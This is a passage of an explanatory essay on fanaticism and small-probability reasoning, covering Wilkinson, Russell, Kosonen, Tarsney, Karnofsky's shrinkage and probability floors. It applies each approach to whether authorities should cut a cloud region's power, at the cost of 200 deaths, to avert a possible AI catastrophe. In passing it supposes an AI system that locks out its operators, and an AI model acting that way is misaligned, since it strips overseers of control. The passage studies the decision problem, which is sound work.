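The tails bet is now better by stochastic dominance, because the only difference is that it gives 2 where the heads bet gives nothing. Adding the same galaxy to two equally good bets has made one better than the other. Russell concludes that our intuitions about distant places are unreliable, and that we should be much less confident in arguments based on them. He considers limiting separability to options with finitely many outcomes, which would avoid the contradiction and still support fanaticism. But he can't see why anyone would believe the limited principle without also believing the general one.

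In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson limits separability differently, applying it only when the distant events are statistically independent of the options. Events in ancient Egypt are independent of a coin tossed today, but the galaxy's winnings in the counterexample depend on the same coin as the bets. The galaxy in the first table is not independent either, so Wilkinson needs a new argument for fanaticism, and that argument applies directly to the shutdown.

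Suppose the advisers are very uncertain how much good the rest of the universe contains. Half the probability lies within 400 million lives of their central estimate, and the rest is spread in long tails above and below. The 200 deaths from the shutdown might keep the universe from reaching a given total value, and so might a catastrophe that killed 8 billion. Whatever the total, the catastrophe would be so much more likely to do so that it remains the greater danger even after multiplying by the probability of five in 10 million. The shutdown therefore gives a better chance of reaching any given total, so by stochastic dominance the authorities should order it. If independent events elsewhere in the universe should not affect the choice, the authorities should order the shutdown even without this uncertainty.

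This result does not assume that anyone should maximise expected value. But together with stochastic dominance, the limited principle implies nearly everything that expected value does, as Wilkinson acknowledges, even when no tiny probabilities are involved. For example, it would be wrong to prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a 51 per cent chance of saving 2,000. Many people will be more confident that such caution is reasonable than that they have found the right principle about ancient Egypt.

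Wilkinson's first paper also has a version about the ancient Indus Valley, of which we know even less. If an opponent of fanaticism is uncertain enough about what happened there, she must prefer a long shot to a safe option. Yet she knows that she would stop preferring the long shot once she learned what archaeologists had discovered, whatever it was. Wilkinson calls this deeply irrational.

Russell replies that fanatics also prefer options when they know that further information is bound to change their minds. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two separate St Petersburg games, one of which pays a small bonus. She prefers the game with the bonus. But whatever it paid, once she learned the amount she would rather play the other game, since any prize is finite and the other game's expected value is infinite. If such a preference is irrational, fanaticism is irrational too.

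Wilkinson's later paper avoids the contradiction by weakening the rule. The weaker rule applies only when every possible discovery leaves you with the same pair of options, with a constant amount of value added to both. Discoveries about the Indus Valley are like this, but learning the result of a St Petersburg game is not. Wilkinson argues for the weaker rule on the grounds that adding the same amount to both options makes no relevant difference between them. In 2021, Russell thought that every consistent position was strange and that it was too early to be confident in any of them. The debate has continued since, including in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024).

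### Uncertainty between moral theories

Someone who rejects fanaticism may still have to act like a fanatic if she gives even a little credence to a theory that implies it. Suppose an official is 99 per cent confident that only people now alive count, and 1 per cent confident that 10¹⁶ future lives count as well. A proposed shutdown would cause 200 deaths and has a one in a billion chance of averting extinction. On the first theory, it saves eight lives in expectation, so she should refuse. On the second, it saves 10 million. If she weights each theory by her confidence in it, the shutdown saves about 100,000 lives in expectation, so she should approve it despite being 99 per cent confident in a theory on which she should refuse.

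Beckstead and Thomas prove a general result of this kind. They assume that you and each theory rank options by expected utility, and that you never go against a ranking shared by all the theories. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utilities are a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory sets no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, and you are a fanatic however little you believe that theory.

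The same mechanism can also prevent a shutdown. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is an even chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, which slightly favours the left, with scores of −1 for left and −2 for right. It has 1 per cent confidence in a duty-based theory, which favours the right, with scores of −10,000 for left and −1,000 for right. Weighted by confidence, the totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

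An official who is 1 per cent confident in a theory on which killing is a million times worse than letting die would be in a similar position. The 200 deaths would weigh as much as two million, far more than the 4,000 lives the shutdown saves in the worked example.

Szabo and colleagues recommend choosing by the weighted median of the theories' scores, or by an average that leaves out extreme scores. If the official is 99 per cent confident in one theory and 1 per cent confident in another, the median follows the first. This keeps a theory she barely believes from deciding her choice. But the median also ignores how much is at stake according to the second theory, which seems wrong if she is only 51 per cent confident in the first.

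### Doing without a formal theory

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) thinks Beckstead and Thomas overlooked a fourth response to the devil. He would refuse the later trades without adopting a formal theory that explains where to stop. He argues that people made reasonable decisions long before decision theory existed, and that a model that works well for ordinary choices may fail for extraordinary ones. Physicists similarly use quantum mechanics and general relativity without expecting either to work everywhere. He thinks we may disregard what decision theory recommends when probabilities fall below some vague threshold, and he declines to say exactly where that threshold is.

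In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this doesn't avoid the problem. If you are disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers, your responses will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not you have a formula for them. Schwitzgebel replied that he doesn't have to commit in advance to any set of responses. A choice about 10⁵⁰⁰ years of life is so unlike anything he has experienced that he can't say what would be reasonable until he faces it, and perhaps not even then.

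That attitude is sensible towards the devil, since nobody expects to meet him. It is harder for a government to adopt, because it has to write a shutdown procedure before the emergency and so commit itself in advance. It is also unclear whether decision theory fails in the case of a shutdown. Schwitzgebel gives one in 10³⁰ as an example of a possible cut-off, and the break-even probability for 8 billion lives is far above that. His view is more useful against a defence that relies on 10⁵² future lives, where the break-even probability is two in 10⁵⁰ and few people could claim to understand either number.

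### Shutdowns at moderate odds and at tiny ones

Opponents of fanaticism can still support many shutdowns. In the earlier example of a system that locks out its operators, the shutdown has a 1 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million could approve this shutdown, and so could someone who thought no disaster can be more than a million times as bad as 200 deaths. Fanaticism matters to the decision only when the case for a shutdown depends on very small probabilities or on an enormous number of future lives.

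Fanatics need not approve the shutdown in the worked example. Fanaticism implies that 200 certain deaths are justified to avoid a five in 10 million chance of some large enough catastrophe, but it doesn't imply that 8 billion deaths is large enough. Suppose the badness of a disaster grows with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.8, so that each further death counts for slightly less. Badness still has no upper limit, so someone who minimises expected badness on this scale is a negative fanatic. But 8 billion deaths are then only about 1.2 million times as bad as 200, instead of 40 million times. A five in 10 million chance of 8 billion deaths is therefore about 0.6 times as bad as 200 certain deaths, and this fanatic would leave the power on. Few people would defend that formula, since the last victim's death is surely as bad as the first, but it shows that the verdict depends on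 how badness grows with the number of deaths as well as on fanaticism.

In *Summary*, a short guide to Wilkinson's first paper, Harris suggests that Wilkinson's arguments strengthen the case for work with a small chance of an enormous benefit, such as lobbying for nuclear disarmament. The arguments might support some shutdowns in the same way, but they all take a probability as given, and nobody has a well-grounded estimate of q for a shutdown. If q were even slightly negative, a fanatic who thought the stakes high enough would have to keep the power on, even if an outage would save the 200 patients instead of killing them.

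## Ignoring probabilities below a floor, or limiting the stakes

Someone who rejects fanaticism still needs a rule for deciding about the shutdown. The simplest is a probability floor, below which she treats any probability as zero. With a floor of one in a million, the five in 10 million chance in the worked example counts as zero, so the 4,000 expected lives saved also fall to zero and only the 200 deaths remain. Alternatively, she could keep every probability and limit how much the stakes can count.

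### Where to put the floor

In 1714, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring probabilities below a floor, to avoid the conclusion that one should pay any price to play the St Petersburg game. He realised that this requires deciding how small a probability must be to be ignored. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) reports later writers' answers.

| Writer | Floor | Reason for choosing it | A q of five in 10 million |
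|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | Below the floor |
| Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The extra chance of dying within a day at 47 compared with 37, which keeps nobody awake | Below the floor |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row | Above the floor |

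Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), where he argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake. He thinks each person may choose their own floor, within reason. That seems acceptable for someone gambling with her own money, but Kosonen finds it less acceptable in ethics. It is also awkward for a government, because two officials with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions about 200 patients only by having picked different floors.

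In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a weaker view, that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to. He allowed that the floor might not apply to choices with a finite number of possible outcomes. Unlike the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes, the shutdown has only a few kinds of outcome that matter, so a Pascalian objector may not be able to use his version.

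Buffon's floor is too high for public policy. Under it, nobody could justify voting by its effect on the result, since even in the closest American states one vote has only about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Monton's floor hardly ever matters. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the break-even probability is one in 50 trillion, which is 40 times his floor, so any shutdown that passes the expected-value test also clears the floor. His floor would block only shutdowns whose defenders assume far more future lives, such as 10⁵².

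Regulators have a similar idea, the de minimis rule, which lets them ignore a small enough risk or treat it very differently from others. HSE's one-in-a-million guideline resembles such a rule, but HSE's action against landlords over gas checks shows that it doesn't treat every risk below that level as zero.

### Probabilities just above and just below

Suppose the floor is one in a million and 8 billion lives are at stake. If q is 1.01 in a million, a shutdown saves 8,080 lives in expectation, which easily justifies 200 deaths. If q is 0.99 in a million, the floor reduces the expected saving from 7,920 lives to zero. The advisers got q by multiplying three guesses, and raising any one of them by 2% would move q from the lower figure to the higher, but nobody can estimate the chance that an alarm is true that precisely.

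Beckstead and Thomas point out that near the floor, the slightest change in probability matters more than any change in the size of the outcome. Imagine that a region's backup system has a 1.01 in a million chance of killing one person, and engineers could replace it with one that has a 0.99 in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth. An official who ignores probabilities below one in a million would have to approve the replacement, because the new risk counts as zero.

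A floor also leaves long shots almost as objectionable as the ones it removes. If the stakes have no limit, a chance of 1.01 in a million can still justify any certain loss, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set a floor that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

They suggest that a vague floor might reduce this problem, since the line between acceptable and objectionable long shots is also vague. An official could then ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance, count a one-in-1,000 chance, and use her judgement in between. This is more believable than a precise cut-off, but the worked example probably falls in the vague zone, where the official most needs an answer.

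### Single outcomes and the tail of the distribution

Whether an AI catastrophe falls below the floor depends on how finely the advisers divide the possibilities. A catastrophe could happen on Monday or Tuesday, by disease or war, and kill 8 billion people or one fewer. Suppose the shutdown had a one in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and the advisers divided that catastrophe into 10,000 equally likely versions. Each version would have a probability of one in 10 million, so a floor of one in a million would remove them all. Kosonen gives the example of dividing extinction by asteroid into the separate hours of 4 January 2055. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that anyone who ignores possibilities below a threshold cannot escape this dependence on how they are divided.

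Ignoring single outcomes also violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and might turn out better. For example, a free precaution with a one in 2 million chance of averting a catastrophe would count as no better than doing nothing. *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (Isaacs, 2016) and *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discuss such violations.

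The obvious repair is to use small probabilities to break ties, so that the official chooses the free precaution. But if the precaution costs even a pound, there is no tie to break, and the official must refuse to spend that pound to save 4,000 lives in expectation. Kosonen also shows that the repair doesn't remove every violation, using an example with a floor of 3 per cent.

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
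|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Second ticket | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second ticket is better, since it pays at least as much as the first in every case. But the chance of winning $100 is below the floor for both tickets, at 1 per cent for the first and 2 per cent for the second. If we ignore that prize and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, the first ticket is worth 50/99 × $10, or about $5.05, and the second is worth 49/98 × $10, or $5, so improving a ticket's prize lowers its calculated value.

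Monton replies that violating dominance shouldn't count against floors in particular, because expected utility theory violates it too. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, it has zero probability of hitting any exact point, so a prize for hitting one point adds nothing to expected utility, although winning it is possible. The reply has some force, but it concerns events of zero probability, whereas the ticket example involves chances of 1 and 2 per cent.

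Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. The official lines up the outcomes from worst to best instead of examining them one by one. She ignores the worst outcomes until their combined probability reaches the floor, does the same at the best end, and uses the ignored outcomes only to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into 10,000 versions then makes no difference, because they are all at the bad end and their combined probability is still one in 1,000. Tail discounting also ranks the two tickets correctly.

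This version gives much less support to the Pascalian objection. Suppose the world faces a 10 per cent risk of AI catastrophe whatever happens in this region, and the shutdown lowers the total risk by five in 10 million.

| What would happen | Probability | Deaths if the power stays on | Deaths if the region shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe either way | 10% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
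| A catastrophe that only the shutdown would prevent | 5 in 10 million | 8 billion | 200 |
| No catastrophe either way | About 90% | 0 | 200 |

An outcome with a 10 per cent probability is not in the tail. The official trims one in a million from the bad end under both options, so the difference between them doesn't change. The shutdown still saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. If there were no other risk of catastrophe, the whole five in 10 million would fall in the tail and she would ignore it. Thornley argued that a high baseline risk doesn't rescue an action with a minute q. An official who uses tail discounting has to disagree, because for her a high baseline makes a minute q count. Kosonen notes that even an unlikely extinction can fall outside the tail if there is a large enough chance of something worse, such as a future full of suffering.

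To ignore q itself, the official would have to ignore the middle row of the table, where her decision makes a difference. Kosonen calls this state discounting. It matches what the objector has in mind, but the result again depends on how people divide up the possibilities, and it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kosonen imagines a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100, and a floor that removes any possibility with a probability below 2 per cent.

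| Number picked | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Ticket C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

A beats B, because the 2 per cent chance of $1,000 just reaches the floor and is worth $20. B beats C, because C's 1 per cent chance of $1,000 falls below the floor and otherwise C pays only $1. The comparison of C with A involves three separate states of the machine, because the number 1 gives the same prize under both options and the number 2 gives different prizes. Numbers 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1 per cent, so both are ignored. That leaves $1 from C against nothing from A, so C beats A. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Letting the floor vary with the context does not avoid this.

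### Ten regions with the same alarm

Suppose ten cloud regions, each under a different authority, receive similar alarms. Each shutdown has a four in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe and would kill 200 people. With a floor of one in a million, every authority ignores its own chance and doesn't shut down its region. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the shutdowns would avert a catastrophe is about four in a million, which is above the floor. A single authority in charge of all ten regions would expect shutting them all down to save 32,000 lives and kill 2,000 people, so it would shut them down.

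Kosonen gives a starker example in which an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it, and if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if each system's operator ignores chances that small, none of them will fire.

Isaacs raised a related difficulty about one person who makes a series of choices. Smith and Monton both answered that she should judge similar choices together, and not ignore a small probability if the combined probability is above her floor. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this reasoning to seat belts. A single car journey is very unlikely to end in a serious crash, but wearing a belt on every journey is a sensible policy against the overall risk. The post adds that this doesn't justify arbitrary sacrifices for every one in a million chance of a very large benefit.

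Kosonen extends the answer to choices by different people. A $10,000 donation to AI safety might lower the risk of catastrophe by only one in 10 billion. But she thinks that $1 billion would plausibly lower it by at least one in 100,000, and that each donor should consider what all the donors can achieve together. Under the same rule, each of the ten authorities should shut down its region. The right decision in London would also depend on how many alarms had sounded in Singapore, even if the two regions had no connection.

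Adding up the chances works only if they are at least partly independent. If a googolplex of people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them gets a reward is no higher than if only one person paid, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. Similarly, if all ten alarms come from one monitoring program and depend on whether the same theory about AI is true, the combined chance may be little more than four in 10 million. The authorities would need to know how the alarms are related before applying a floor to them.

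The hospital deaths raise the same issue. If the 200 deaths fall at random among 10 million people who rely on the region's hospitals, each person's risk is one in 50,000. That is below Buffon's floor, so an official who applied that floor to each person separately would conclude that the shutdown harmed nobody. Kosonen makes this point with the example of people firing guns into the air at a crowded celebration. Each bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but likely to hit someone. A floor has to apply to the total harm, or it would excuse almost any danger spread over a large enough crowd.

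### Paying to remove the switch

Tail discounting avoids the problems with dominance, but Kosonen shows that someone who uses it can still pay for something they could have had for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many regard it as a sign of irrational preferences. Kosonen's example mixes a fifty-fifty gamble between winning $1 and losing $1 million into a lottery that almost always pays $1. The following version applies it to an emergency switch.

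Suppose an official who ignores probabilities below one in a million is planning for next year, and no other catastrophe threatens. There is a 1.5 in a million chance that a certain alarm will sound. If it does, there is an even chance that the AI will kill everyone unless the authorities shut down the region. The shutdown would certainly stop the AI but would kill 200 people.

If the official always leaves the power on, the chance of catastrophe is 0.75 in a million, which is below her floor, so she ignores it. If she shuts the region down whenever the alarm sounds, the chance that 200 people die is 1.5 in a million, which is above her floor, so she counts it against that plan. She therefore prefers to leave the power on. But she knows that if the alarm did sound, she would face an even chance of 8 billion deaths and would use the switch. To prevent this, she would pay engineers a small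 sum today to remove the switch, even though she could get the same result for free by keeping it and never using it.

She could avoid paying by being resolute, which means choosing a plan and sticking to it. She would then leave the power on after the alarm sounded, despite even odds of human extinction. Kosonen considers this untenable, and it is hard to disagree. Kosonen adds that wanting to restrict one's own later choices in this way is irrational whether or not anyone makes money from it.

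People who maximise expected value and see no limit to the stakes are also vulnerable to money pumps. The known examples need something like the St Petersburg game, with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas ignoring probabilities below a floor causes trouble with just one alarm and one switch. That trouble matters for governments because they plan for emergencies while each one is still very improbable. If they applied a floor at that stage, they might have no procedure for an emergency in which nearly everyone would agree to a shutdown.

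### A cap on how bad a disaster can be

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to bound how good or bad any outcome can be, as de Blanc suggested. The official then counts small probabilities in full, but nobody can overwhelm her calculation by describing ever larger catastrophes. Kosonen explains that the standard axioms of expected utility theory also support this approach, since they imply such bounds.

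The effect of a bound depends on where it is. A simple formula for the badness of n deaths is

badness = K × n ÷ (K + n)

where K is the cap. When n is much smaller than K, badness is almost equal to the number of deaths. As n grows, badness approaches K but never reaches it. The table compares two caps, with a q of five in 10 million.

| Lives at stake | Badness if K is 8 billion | Badness the shutdown averts in expectation | Badness if K is 100 million | Badness the shutdown averts in expectation |
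|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 2,000 | 99 million | 49 |
| 10¹⁶ | Just under 8 billion | 4,000 | Just under 100 million | 50 |

The 200 hospital deaths have a badness of 200 under either cap. Under the higher cap, adding 10¹⁶ future lives only doubles the benefit of the shutdown, whereas without a cap it would multiply the benefit by more than a million. The cap therefore limits how much the defence can rely on vast future populations. But the shutdown is still favoured when the official counts only people now alive, because its expected benefit is 2,000, compared with the 200 hospital deaths.

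The lower cap reverses the decision, but it requires the official to treat the death of everyone on Earth as less than twice as bad as 100 million deaths, which have a badness of 50 million on this formula. Even a cap that counts every death up to a limit and none beyond it would need a limit of 400 million or less to block the worked example. Few people who object to Pascalian reasoning believe that killing 8 billion people is no worse than killing 400 million.

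A bound also makes the badness of a death depend on how many other people have died. If K is 100 million and the official counts all deaths together, a pandemic that had already killed 100 million people would make each hospital death count only a quarter as much. Kosonen similarly finds that close to a bound, once a possible outcome contains enough suffering, the chance to give one person a lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of adding a vast number of miserable lives.

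She also proves that people who measure value by total well-being and then put a bound on it will sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. For example, suppose, unrealistically, that everyone on Earth is equally likely to be one of the 200 patients. The shutdown then gives each person a one in 40 million chance of dying in hospital and spares them a five in 10 million chance of dying in the catastrophe, which is twenty times larger. Everyone has reason to want the shutdown, but an official with the lower cap refuses it. In reality, the patients all live near the region and bear all the harm from the shutdown, so they could reasonably object, but the cap doesn't depend on where they live.

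### Risk aversion can favour the shutdown

Formal theories of risk aversion often imply that killing 200 people for a tiny chance of preventing a worse catastrophe is the cautious choice, even though refusing may look more cautious. This is because a cautious person worries most about the worst outcome, which here is the catastrophe.

The most prominent of these theories, which Beckstead and Thomas describe, is the philosopher Lara Buchak's. She replaces the probabilities in an expected value with weights, which she calculates from a function r that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If there are two possible outcomes and the worse one has probability p, the better one gets a weight of r(1 − p) and the worse one gets the rest, 1 − r(1 − p).

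A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p². On a coin toss, she would give the better result a weight of 25 per cent and the worse one 75 per cent. In general the worse outcome gets

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

which is almost exactly 2p when p is small. If no other catastrophe threatens, leaving the power on carries a five in 10 million chance of 8 billion deaths, and this now has a weight of one in a million. The expected saving from the shutdown rises from 4,000 lives to 8,000, and the break-even probability falls from one in 40 million to one in 80 million.

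The effect shrinks as the risk of catastrophe from other causes rises. If that risk is 10 per cent, the shutdown's benefit counts 1.8 times as much as in expected value theory, which is equivalent to 7,200 lives. At 50 per cent the increase disappears, and above that this kind of risk aversion makes the benefit count for less than in expected value theory.

An objector may say that this is the wrong kind of caution. She wants to avoid killing people for nothing, so she applies the same function to the difference her decision makes. Compared with leaving the power on, the shutdown almost certainly adds 200 deaths, and has a five in 10 million chance of saving nearly 8 billion lives. Saving those lives is now the better outcome, so its weight is the square of its probability, or 2.5 in 10 trillion. Multiplied by 8 billion, that gives 0.002 lives, far fewer than the 200 lost, so the shutdown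 fails. It would pass only if q were at least about one in 6,300.

This comes close to the intuition behind the Pascalian objection, but the answer depends on what would happen if the official did nothing. Suppose an automatic cut-out will switch the region off in ten minutes unless she cancels it. Cancelling would almost certainly save 200 lives, with a five in 10 million chance of causing 8 billion deaths. The catastrophe is now the worse outcome, so its weight doubles, and she should let the shutdown go ahead. An official who reasons this way would keep the power on or let it be cut depending on which was the default, even though the patients and the AI system would be the same. Someone who thinks that causing deaths is worse than allowing them may accept the difference, but that belief would justify it without any need for risk aversion.

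Risk aversion doesn't protect her from enormous stakes either. If she counts 10¹⁶ future lives, even a weight of 2.5 in 10 trillion saves 2,500 lives in expectation, which again outweighs the 200 deaths. Beckstead and Thomas point out more generally that however much Buchak's function shrinks a small probability, a large enough benefit can make up for it unless value is bounded.

### Ordinary odds and extreme odds

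Barrett notes in *In Defence of Moderation* that many plausible decision theories run into difficulty when probabilities are extremely low and values extremely high. He compares them to a theory in physics that works well for ordinary objects but not at extreme speeds. Tarsney offers an explanation of why this might happen that doesn't require a floor on probabilities or a cap on the stakes.

He proposes that stochastic dominance is the only rule a rational person has to follow. It rules out an option only if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. On its own this rule is very permissive. Leaving the power on gives a better chance that nobody dies, while shutting it down gives a better chance of avoiding 8 billion deaths, so neither option dominates and the official may choose either.

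The result can change once she considers her background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about everything her decision doesn't affect. Tarsney compares her to a young woman choosing a pension fund. The woman cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on the uncertain value of her other assets. Similarly, an official who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there is already. Tarsney proves that with enough uncertainty of the right kind, an option with a higher expected value comes to dominate, even though it didn't before. He also proves that this is harder when the higher expected value depends on a smaller probability of a more extreme outcome.

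The argument from Wilkinson's later paper favoured the shutdown through the same mechanism, with half the probability within 400 million lives of the central estimate. The table gives the smallest such range that would make the shutdown dominate, assuming the same long-tailed (Cauchy) distribution and 200 hospital deaths.

| Chance that the shutdown averts the catastrophe | Lives at stake | Half the probability must lie within at least |
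|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 billion | 15,000 lives |
| 5 in 10 million | 8 billion | 300 million lives |
| 5 in 10 million | 10¹⁶ | 290 million lives |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁵² | About 10³² lives |

When engineers have watched a system lock out its operators and the chance is 1 per cent, very little background uncertainty about the rest of the world is enough to require the official to shut it down. At five in 10 million, she must be much more uncertain before the shutdown is required. Raising the stakes from 8 billion lives to 10¹⁶ barely changes how uncertain she must be, because that depends mainly on the probability, so a mugger gains almost nothing by naming a larger number. At one in 10³⁰, the official would need to be uncertain about more lives than most people can imagine. If she isn't, she may refuse the gamble even though its expected value is enormous.

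In the worked example, whether the official must order the shutdown depends partly on what she cares about. If she cares about the total value of all lives, past and present, she probably has enough uncertainty to be required to order it, since nobody knows to within 300 million how many people have ever lived. If she cares only about the consequences of her own decision, she has no such uncertainty and may choose either option under Tarsney's rule. If the official's uncertainty followed a bell curve, whose tails are much thinner, the shutdown would never dominate, however wide the curve.

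Tarsney accepts that making such a decision depend on how much the official knows about distant times and places seems implausible at first, but he defends this dependence. His theory also protects the patients less than a floor would, because when neither option dominates, the official may either spare them or order the shutdown.

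## Discounting estimates that rest on little evidence

Floors, caps and rules about risk all take q as given, but the five in 10 million in the worked example is only the product of three guesses. A second team of advisers could put q for the same shutdown at five in a billion, or five in 100,000, without making any obvious mistake. Gelman and colleagues' figure for the average American voter, one in 60 million, is smaller than the worked example's q but much better supported, because another statistician with the same polls should get a similar result. An official can therefore distrust the guess about the shutdown without ignoring small probabilities in general, but she needs a way to decide how much to discount it.

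### Moving a rough estimate towards experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a method for discounting poorly supported estimates in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He complains that people who choose by explicit formulas rank options by their estimated value and ignore how reliable each estimate is. Yet a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for reliability by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review then scores about 3.8, while one with a hundred scores about 4.9.

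Shrinkage applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action will do. The official starts with a prior, which describes how much good such actions usually do. Say it has a mean of zero and a variance of v. She then receives an estimate, x, whose error has a variance of e. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

x × v ÷ (v + e)

If e is much smaller than v, she can take the estimate almost literally. If e is much larger, she should almost ignore it. (Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.)

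In a Pascal's mugging, the error grows with the claim. Suppose v is 1 and the standard deviation of the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, x. Then e is x², and the adjusted value is x ÷ (x² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the mugger does worse by naming a bigger number. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of assuming that a claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless and multiplying its stated value by the remaining 0.01 per cent. That discount is fixed, so a large enough claim will always overcome it.

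For the cloud region, suppose the official's experience of emergency orders gives her a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 lives saved.

| Estimated lives saved | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | About 3,450 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | About 235 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | About 25 |

If the advisers could estimate the saving to within about 10 per cent, it would easily justify a shutdown that causes 200 deaths. If the true saving could just as easily be zero, the shutdown is only just justified, and an equally rough estimate ten times larger would not justify it.

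The result depends heavily on the prior. With a standard deviation of 500 lives, the figure in the second row would fall to about 62 and the shutdown would fail. Karnofsky admits that people can dispute which past actions belong in the comparison. David Barry, a reader of his post, showed how much this matters for a charity treating a parasitic disease. He started with an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it was near the top of the range for such charities. If the cost-effectiveness of most of them fell within a tenfold range, the typical cost would be about $260 per life. With a ten-thousandfold range, it would be about $4,500. An official has even less evidence for choosing a prior, because no past evacuation or product recall could have saved 8 billion people.

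In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky argues for sometimes giving less weight to the shakier of two expected values even after someone has tried to adjust it for uncertainty. If the adjustment was complete, a second discount counts the same doubt twice. But people seldom adjust enough, so it may bring them closer to the right answer.

### Priors with heavy tails

The most striking part of Karnofsky's result comes from his use of a bell curve. Under that curve, a value 100 standard deviations from the mean is so improbable that hardly any evidence could make it believable. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but said that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is the right prior for Pascal's mugging.

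In the next table, the long-tailed Cauchy distribution from the calculations about background uncertainty replaces the bell curve. The error still follows a bell curve with standard deviation x.

| Claimed value, x | Adjusted value, bell-curve prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, a mugger gains almost nothing and loses nothing by raising his claim from 10 to a million. Far out in a Cauchy distribution, values above 1,000 are a tenth as likely as values above 100. If they were a third as likely, the adjusted value would grow roughly with the square root of the claim, and a large enough claim would again outweigh its improbability. The simplicity rule that troubled Yudkowsky has a far heavier tail still, because numbers as large as a googolplex can be defined in so few words.

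Heavy tails are realistic for disasters, since a few wars and pandemics account for most of the deaths. An official who expected every emergency to resemble the ones she had handled would be badly unprepared. Shrinkage is a sound reason to mark down a rough estimate of 4,000 lives, but it does not guarantee that enormous claims will shrink to nothing.

### Choosing the highest of many estimates

An estimate can also mislead because of how it was selected. Suppose the official is choosing among ten emergency measures, each of which would save 100 lives. Her advisers' estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. If she picks the measure with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 1,640 lives, but the measure will save only 100. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even when every estimate is honest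 and unbiased, because the highest one is usually high partly by luck.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses the problem in philanthropy, where Luke Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both recommended Bayesian adjustments such as shrinkage. If all the errors are equally large, shrinkage lowers every estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged. The lower estimates matter when the estimated benefit of the best measure must still be large enough to justify 200 deaths.

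The curse gets worse as the number of estimates grows. If a monitoring office examines 100 equally safe cloud regions and shows the minister only the most alarming estimate, that estimate will overstate the risk by an average of 2.5 standard deviations. The minister should ask how many other regions the office examined.

### Ranges of probability and margins of error

Shrinkage still produces a single number. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't support one can use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. Suppose the advisers regard any value of *a* (the chance that the alarm is true) between 0.1 and 10 per cent as reasonable, and allow the same tenfold error either way for *c* and *s*. Leaving *h* aside, *q* then lies between five in 10 billion and five in 10,000, and the shutdown saves between four and 4 million lives in expectation. There are several rules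 for choosing when the range is this wide.

| Rule | Result for this range |
|---|---|
| One option is better only if it is better at every probability in the range | Neither is better |
| Choose the option whose worst expected toll is lowest | Shut down, since 200 deaths is fewer than 4 million |
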